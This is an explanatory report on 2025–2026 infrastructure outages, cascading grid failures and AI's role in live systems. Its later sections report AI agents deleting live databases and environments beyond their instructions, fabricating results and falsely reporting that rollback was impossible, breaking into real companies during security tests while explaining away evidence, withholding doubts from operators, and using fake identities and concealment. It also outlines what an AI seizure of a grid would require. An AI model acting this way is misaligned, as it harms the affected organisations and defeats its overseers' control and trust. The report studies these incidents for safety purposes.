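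Microsoft has explained its outage in the most detail. In July it updated the gateway servers that connect users to email and other services. Under heavy load, the update made too many tasks wait for the same internal resource, until a server ran out of processing power and memory. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the load tests focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder. The defect went unnoticed for more than three months.

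Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams app had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. The preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14%, which would leave each remaining server with about 16% more work (1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16). When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to the next one, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

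Microsoft's automatic recovery couldn't handle so many failures, and waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. The faulty change was months old, so staff could not fix the problem by reversing the latest one and had to write a new update. According to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, users were affected for almost 24 hours.

The NSA, a US intelligence agency, lost much of the use of its internal classified network. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency told staff to stagger their arrivals because logging in strained the system most. By 20 November the network appeared to be fixed, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

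US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that hostile actors had caused these failures and that each had a different cause (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). His statement was about hackers, so it does not rule out a mistake by a company's own AI. JPMorgan and Apple have published too little for outsiders to rule one out, but nothing they have published suggests one.

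### Patching in a hurry

AI may still have contributed indirectly, by finding security flaws faster than organisations can comfortably fix them. Once a supplier releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to identify the flaw. Google reported in November that attackers now use AI to do this. Operators therefore have less time to test a patch before they install it, and an untested patch can stop a system from restarting.

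The NSA's outage is the only one of the four that an official has linked to this. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some of the agency's systems did "not come back up" after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Matishak's source confirmed that explanation, but the agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws announced in October, but Matishak reported that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the outage, so the link is plausible but unproven. Microsoft has not disclosed the purpose of its July update, so there is no basis for making the same link for its outage.

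More patches will probably mean more outages, even if the quality of the patches stays the same. Suppose one patch in 500 causes a serious failure. An organisation that installs 20 a year can expect such a failure about once in 25 years, but one that installs 200 can expect it every two and a half years. Rushed testing would raise the rate further. In the same week as the NSA's outage, US authorities called on organisations to install another urgent patch, for a flaw in the programming language Java that the security company Calif had found with help from AI.

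Waiting is dangerous too, because attackers may already be using the flaw. Operators often compromise by patching a few machines first, watching them for a few hours, and then patching the rest. This would catch a fault like the one in a 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which stopped millions of computers from starting. It would not have caught Microsoft's defect, which appeared only when demand was high and capacity was low. To recover from faults like that, operators also need to be able to restore the previous version months later.

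## Electricity and failures that spread between systems

Telephone exchanges, data centres, card terminals and railway signals all need electricity, so a long power cut can stop them together. Backup power delays some of these failures. Traffic lights usually go dark immediately, many mobile masts have batteries that last a few hours, and a large data centre can run on diesel for as long as lorries bring fuel. A card terminal with a charged battery may still not work, because the shop's router or the nearest mast has no power.

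Power companies in turn need communications, because grid operators rely on data links to monitor distant substations. When the links fail, operators phone neighbouring control rooms and type in the readings by hand. A blackout that also disables the phones is therefore harder to end.

### How far one failure spreads

In a cascading failure, one failure causes others in connected systems. The simplest way to estimate its size is a branching model. Suppose each failure causes *m* others on average. The first failure causes *m* more, those cause *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the sum is finite:

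expected total = 1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

| m | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The last column assumes that the number of knock-on failures follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts. As *m* rises from 0.9 to 0.99, that column barely changes, but the expected total grows tenfold. An operator who only watches how often small faults spread could easily miss the difference. The expected total grows without limit as *m* approaches 1, and above 1 a single failure can keep spreading until almost everything has failed.

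In a power grid, *m* can rise during a cascade because when a line disconnects, its current moves to other lines almost instantly and brings them closer to their limits.

### Networks that depend on each other

Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled how failures spread between two interdependent networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). In their model, each power station depends on one communications server, and each server depends on one power station. A station or server also fails if it is cut off from the largest surviving part of its own network. When some stations fail at random, their servers fail too. This cuts off other servers, and the stations that depend on those servers then shut down.

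They proved that such a pair of networks can collapse suddenly, whereas a single network shrinks gradually as its parts fail. If the parts of a single network have four random links each on average, some of it stays connected until three-quarters of them have failed. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse completely after about 39% of the parts of one have failed. Just before that point, almost a third of each network still works. They also found that having a few very well-connected parts, which helps a single network survive random failures, makes interdependent networks more fragile.

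Real grids differ from this model in several ways. Many phone masts and control centres have batteries, so they don't fail as soon as the power does. In a real grid, *m* depends on how much current each line carries as well as on which lines are connected. Perhaps most importantly, the model counts only the largest connected part as working, whereas a piece of a real grid can keep working after it separates if it has enough generators for its customers. The result is a good reason to install backup power at communications sites, but it can't be used to predict how many failures a particular country's grid would survive.

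### The silent alarms of 14 August 2003

A blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event, and no further alarms reached the control room. The company had no way to alert operators that the alarm system had failed, so they took the silence to mean that all was well. At 14:41 the main server failed, and its software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

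The failures triggered automatic pages to the company's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. Paper charts on the wall drew flat lines because the pens kept repeating their last reading, and nobody appears to have noticed. When a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operators had no record of it. They used their outdated information to discount such warnings.

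Starting at 15:05, three major power lines disconnected after touching trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim. Operators told the computer staff about the alarm problem at 15:42, 24 minutes before the cascade. The task force judged that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the cascade. Those 1,500 megawatts were about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost.

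At 16:05:57, another important line disconnected because its high current and low voltage made its protective relay respond as if there were a short circuit. Other lines overloaded and disconnected in turn. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had stopped. The task force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade like this once it has started.

The cascade ended partly because its effects weakened with distance and denser parts of the grid could absorb them. Most of New England separated from the failing area and kept its power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

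AI did not cause this blackout, as the alarm program was conventional software. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reported that the fault was somewhere in four million lines of code. Engineers eventually identified a race condition, the same type of error that brought down AWS in 2025. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid, objected in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to blaming a failed alarm processor or a tree, and held the people and companies responsible. That is fair insofar as people had neglected the trees and the computer staff had not spoken to the operators. But when no alarms appear, even a diligent operator needs some way to check that the alarm system is working.

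### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The operators in 2003 had almost two hours to act, but in 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity within half a minute of the first major disconnection. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the first blackout in Europe caused by voltage that was too high.

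Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, the energy that alternating current moves back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Operators can absorb this power with generators or with shunt reactors, which are large coils they connect when needed.

Voltage in Spain had varied noticeably since 10:30 that morning. Around midday, operators damped oscillations, but their measures also reduced the load on power lines and raised the voltage. They had disconnected some reactors when the voltage was low. By 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand.

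| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, and Spain and Portugal lost step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

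Every generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not adjust it when the voltage changed. Some conventional plants also absorbed less than the rules required.

The automatic defence made little difference. It cut off customers when the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But disconnecting them also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The investigators therefore recommended updating these defences to handle fast voltage changes. Faster automatic control of the reactors might well have helped too, since nobody could have switched them by hand in 24 seconds.

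The power cut also disrupted phones, payments and trains. Mobile networks worked at first, but many masts lost service as their batteries ran down. Within roughly five hours, Cloudflare measured internet traffic about 80% below normal in Spain and 90% below normal in Portugal. Part of that drop came from home routers being off, so the figures overstate the damage to the networks. Many shops could accept only cash, and cash machines had stopped working. In Spain, rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains.

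Most power stations need electricity to start. According to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency, operators used hydroelectric plants and the connections to France and Morocco to help restore the supply. The trade site Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, so a phone mast with a few hours of battery power could not keep working until the end.

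AI did not cause this blackout either, and investigators found no single root cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists the oscillations, voltage control, generator behaviour and uneven ways of stabilising the grid as factors. The blackout supports the fear of a failure too fast for people to stop, although there had been some warning in the grid's voltage that morning.

### One supplier, millions of failures

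Systems can also fail together without affecting one another, if they share a component. Engineers call this a common cause.

Suppose a bank has two data centres, each out of service 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose they run the same security program, and it stops both of them 0.1% of the time. Both will be down for at least nine hours a year, even though no failure spreads from one to the other.

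On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company's security program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can start early and watch for attacks. An error there can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a small mismatch went unnoticed. A template for detecting attacks had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. Testers had set the last field to accept anything, so the program never tried to read its value. The July update was the first to require a specific value there. A checking tool approved the update because it was designed as if all 21 values would be available. Customers' computers crashed when they tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of the list.

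The faulty update was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had received it crashed each time they restarted, and staff often had to repair them one by one. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

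TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected less than 1% of Windows computers. The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because hospitals and airlines were among the customers. CrowdStrike uses AI to detect attacks, but the faulty file contained detection rules separate from the company's AI models. CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages only after the crash.

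### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Many organisations build their AI systems on a handful of language models. If one provider has an outage or releases a bad update, all its customers may have trouble at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Using several providers solves that problem only if their models don't share weaknesses.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

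*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

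Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. A correlation of 0 would mean unrelated errors, and 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. For models with similarly large errors, the benefit of averaging *n* forecasts follows from the correlation *r*:

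remaining error variance = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

Averaging three models whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.77 removes only about 15% of the error variance. At *r* = 0.2, a typical value for people, it would remove 53%. This comparison may exaggerate how much more alike the models' errors are, because the human figure comes from earlier research and some events surprise everyone.

None of these tests measured failures in infrastructure. Even if two grid operators used models with the same blind spot, the situation that exposes it might never arise for both on the same day. The danger of simultaneous failure is greatest when many models receive the same information at once, as trading models do, or when everyone installs the same update. The results cast doubt on the popular safeguard of using a second language model to check the first. A power company would get a more independent check from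 a conventional calculation of whether its lines could carry the load.

### AI in the control room

Grid operators mainly use AI for advice. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that it helps power companies forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. An expert told Wilden that most power companies could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. In New York, companies also use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the state's regulators consider this growing dependence a risk to critical infrastructure.

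California's grid operator has gone further and uses AI agents in daily operations. Each day it receives more than 500 requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that each night the agents analyse more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes and flag anything unusual. Staff make the final decisions. Khuhro works for the company that supplies the system and gives no error rate, so it is hard to judge how many dangerous requests the agents would miss. Automation bias could also lead staff to check unflagged requests less carefully.

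Another use is sorting alarms, since hundreds of them can hide the important one in an emergency. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes a tool for this under development at a US national laboratory. But FirstEnergy's experience suggests that such a tool needs an independent signal to show that it is still working.

AI also affects the grid by using electricity. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same time, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The common cause was again a shared response, as their protective systems had all reacted to the disturbance in the same way. A sudden loss of demand can push up voltage and frequency. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* warns that such changes limit operators' ability to respond, and NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry*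 (2026) covers how companies should model, monitor and protect these loads. At present, sudden losses of demand are a more immediate danger to the grid than AI taking over a control room.

### Faster than people or AI

The devices that respond to an electrical fault mostly follow fixed rules, because the fault could damage equipment before a person read the alarm.

| What responds | Typical speed | How it decides |
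|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Can act in under 0.1 seconds | Fixed limits on local measurements |
| Automatic load shedding | Within a second or so | Fixed limits, usually on frequency |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | A fixed formula |
| Language model | Seconds to minutes | Training and the information it receives |
| Control-room operator | Minutes | Judgement and procedures |

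North American operators must also assess the reliability of the whole system every 30 minutes, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. These assessments are frequent enough to help operators prepare for the next failure but far too slow to stop a cascade. A small trained model could respond as quickly as a relay, but its owner would have to show that it works during faults that are too rare to provide much training data.

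Relays would also limit some of the damage from a faulty AI system by disconnecting any line or generator that its commands dangerously overloaded. But relays protect equipment, not customers' supply. An AI agent with permission to open circuit breakers could black out a city by opening them one after another, and the relays might never respond, because opening a breaker does not overload the line it disconnects.

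## AI agents and attackers inside live systems

People fear that an AI system could seize control of live systems, and that criminals could use AI to damage them. Neither can happen unless the AI has access. An agent with permission to open circuit breakers already has access that a hostile government might spend months trying to gain. So far, agents have entered live systems when the owners let them in, when the agents broke in during tests, and when attackers sent them.

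### Agents that had permission

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the SaaStr network for software founders, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which nothing should be changed, and had repeated the instruction several times, but the agent still deleted his live database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, it also fabricated test results and data.

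The agent then reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself and suspected the agent had either made up this claim or not known the options. In a bank, such a false report could do more harm than the deletion, because staff who believed it might spend days rebuilding records they could have restored in minutes.

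Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change live data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that a mistaken command during development would affect only a copy.

Amazon's AWS had a similar case in December 2025. Engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, work on a live system, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. In one region of mainland China, the deletion interrupted a tool that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

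Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also said, in the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that these changes did not require a second person's approval, as they normally would.

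Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose it. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but a competent one would probably have looked for a less drastic repair. The Decoder reports a second incident, involving another Amazon agent, and quotes an employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". These two cases cannot show whether agents cause more outages than people do, because Amazon has not published how many changes its agents made without trouble.

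An agent can also do damage through a person who acts on its advice. In early 2026, an agent at Meta gave an employee inaccurate technical advice. Bonifield (2026) reported in The Verge that, as a result, Meta staff had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. Having a person in the loop didn't prevent the incident, because the employee trusted the advice.

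### Break-ins during security tests

AI companies test how well their models can hack through "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. The network is supposed to be a closed copy of a real one. In 2026, several companies discovered that their models had broken into real organisations during these exercises.

Anthropic described four of these incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. In each case, the Claude model's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

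Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. The fictional target had the same name as a real company. Meta confirmed one break-in by its model. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's statement, which blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

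| Model | What it did | What happened when signs showed that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the fictional target's name in four runs, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
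| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It explained the signs away |
| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It eventually stopped |
| Google Gemini | Entered three companies' systems | It stopped |
| Meta Muse Spark | Exploited a flaw in another company's system | Meta did not say when it confirmed the case |

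OpenAI had a more serious case in July. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas the Meta and Anthropic models had gained access through a configuration error. The OpenAI models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found the first three incidents on 24 July, although the earliest had happened in April, and found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours, so someone watching could have intervened.

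*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was "taken aback" that the companies had not monitored their models in real time. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned Meta in a letter that a more capable model could compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems if such gaps remained. This worry is reasonable, but none of these companies has reported that its models reached equipment controlling a physical process.

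### Why Anthropic called it reckless

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had false information about where they were. By September it had changed its mind and found both biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

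The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reasoned that the evidence came from real systems in about 1% of its actions.

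Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. When it added signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility much more often but was about as likely to go ahead as before. The model gave up its original plan only when it was told outright that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of the replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

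Anthropic also ran replays in which it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. An operator who tells an agent to stay within limits, sees it comply and turns to something else may therefore have less protection than it seems.

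Anthropic found that in the four incidents the models did not try to hide or delete evidence of their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. But Mythos 5 did not always disclose its doubts. When asked whether its actions might be causing real harm, it said they might be in 13% of cases, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

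Anthropic was judging its own product and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation. Even so, Anthropic's published findings are unflattering. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for a system connected to anything important.

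These cases resemble Stix and colleagues' example of an agent that mistakes a live control system for a test copy. They also show how a model can make that mistake worse by dismissing evidence that the system is live. An engineer who tells an agent "this is only a test" may remove its main reason to be careful.

### Deception in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July that did involve concealment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

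In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used.

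AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, disabled some safeguards and not told them to leave real people alone. Some tasks appeared impossible to solve within the rules because of a mistake in the instructions, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI does not know whether or when the agents recognised that their actions were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the figures are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

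The response was more encouraging than at the AI companies. An automatic alert about unusual traffic led staff to end every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI concluded that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented the worst outcomes.

### Attackers with AI agents

Attackers connect AI models to hacking tools using software called agentic offensive frameworks, which companies originally built to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more of these attacks since September. The agency said AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. It also said the tools didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do.

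AI agents can still increase the danger by making attacks faster and cheaper. Suppose 10,000 organisations have the same old weakness and a criminal group can attack ten a week. The group would need 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, to reach them all. With AI agents that attack 1,000 a week, it would need only ten weeks. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar point in November, saying that the risk comes from old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

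Defenders also have less time to respond. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker whose agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems without an operator. Such an attack could begin and end before a security team that reviews its alerts every morning sees any sign of it.

The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had used AI against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The warning named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week it had responded to "numerous" incidents. The US Department of Agriculture, which had outages in November, also reported a cybersecurity incident.

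Two terms in the FBI's warning could mislead the public. The first is "SI-enabled", where SI stands for "super intelligence". US agencies now use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order. It does not imply that the attacks involve a superhuman machine. The second is "critical infrastructure", which the FBI defines to include government and law enforcement. An attack on a police force's records would therefore fit the warning, even though it would not stop trains or cut off electricity.

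The warning focuses on ARTEX, a free hacking framework released in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. GitHub, which hosted the software, no longer offered it after 8 October. A survey of the internet up to late November still found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers, but the number shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool once people have copied it.

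Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain these attacks automatically but have a person approve payments. This makes sense because an automatic defence can isolate a computer before an attacker's agent moves to the next one, while most payments can wait a few minutes for a person to check them.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in "Double Trouble" (November 2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At the October rate, 30 days would bring about 1,550 reports, roughly eight times the spring level. Investigators suspect AI in many of these breaches, but the totals do not show how many would have happened without it. One attack on a shared supplier can also produce reports from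 many of its customers.

The finding that AI brings nothing new has at least one exception. eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow* describes the first case Google had seen of a hacking group using AI-generated code to exploit a flaw that defenders did not know about. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the best models changes the risk for every organisation. The agency's reassurance in November was about the attacks it had seen so far, not about future ones.

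### Weaknesses in cryptography

"Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", released on 5 December, reports that, while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

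Infrastructure uses cryptography to authenticate software updates as well as to keep data secret. A digital signature lets a device check that an update came from its manufacturer. If attackers could forge that signature, many devices would install a malicious update without anyone breaking into them. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they briefed can say whether the new weaknesses would make such forgery possible.

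The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks use online. The two AI companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Banks can make much of this change by updating software, but some industrial controllers are too old or too slow for the new algorithms, so operators would have to replace those controllers.

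Some industrial equipment would be no less secure, because it accepts commands without any cryptographic check. It relies on keeping outsiders off the network, which is another reason to separate it from office computers.

### The attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity companies. About 225,000 customers lost power. In a 2016 report for the electricity industry, Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway found that the attackers had spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, learning how each one worked, before they cut the power.

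The attackers also tried to delay recovery. They damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies' control rooms could no longer close the breakers remotely. They erased computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to repair, and more than two months later workers still had to operate some equipment manually.

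A year later, attackers cut power in Kyiv for about an hour with a program that opened breakers automatically. Part of the program was apparently meant to disable protective relays, but it failed because it addressed them incorrectly. Neither attack involved AI.

### What a lasting seizure would require

Someone who enters a power company's network may be able to cause a blackout, but keeping control of the grid is much harder. A grid that nobody can run leaves nothing to control, so an attacker or an AI that wanted to hold it for weeks would have to keep supply and demand balanced while its owners tried to take it back.

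That requires knowledge of the physical process. A controller may store the number 40 without indicating whether it is a temperature, a pressure or a valve position. Engineers at the site know which it is from drawings, experience and walking around the plant. Some of that knowledge may not be written down, and an AI could not steal any that isn't by copying files.

AI has lowered this obstacle somewhat. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a version of Claude Mythos completed an AISI exercise called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. The exercise imitates an attack on an industrial control system, but has no defenders trying to remove the intruder. The result is good evidence that a model can work out enough about unfamiliar equipment to disrupt it, but much weaker evidence that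 a model could run a real plant.

An attacker would also need to reach many dissimilar systems. The three Ukrainian companies used different control software, and the attackers had to learn each one. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of taking over any one company and needs to control 20 at the same time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. AI agents can improve these odds by working on many companies at once and adapting code to each. A shared supplier would improve them much more, because one break-in could give access to all 20 companies.

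Perhaps the hardest requirement is to prevent recovery. If an attacker repeatedly disrupts a service and staff repeatedly restore it, the share of time it spends out of action is

share of time out = recovery time ÷ (recovery time + time until the next successful attack)

The recovery time in the first two examples below is the six hours from Ukraine. The other numbers are invented.

| Recovery time | Time until the next successful attack | Share of time out |
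|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 60 days | 0.4% |
| 6 hours | 2 days | 11% |
| 4 days | 2 days | 67% |

Faster attacks can therefore turn a rare nuisance into a serious problem even if they use only old weaknesses. But the service is down most of the time only if the attacker also makes recovery slow. The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that staff learn nothing from each attack. They could close the weakness, or disconnect the computers and run the equipment by hand. An AI agent cannot stop a technician from turning a switch inside a substation, however many times it retries a password.

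Sabotage that damages equipment is a more realistic way to make an outage last than keeping control of the network. A large transformer can take a year or more to replace, so an attacker who destroyed several could cause long blackouts without staying in the network. Protective relays make such damage difficult but not impossible.

An AI acting alone would also need computers to run on, and usually money and accounts. During its run, Mythos 5 tried and failed to obtain money and a phone number, but found a way to open the account it needed without them. The agents in these tests ran on machines that their developers or testers could switch off. A criminal's agent may be harder to stop, because the criminal can pay for new computers and restart it elsewhere.

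AI has helped attackers break into live systems far more than it has helped them stay there. The remaining protection comes largely from varied equipment, relays with fixed limits, and people who can work without the computers. Staff at Ukraine's power companies knew how to close breakers by hand and restored power in six hours. A company that no longer has manual controls, or workers who understand them, might need days.

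## Safeguards, off switches and legal duties of oversight

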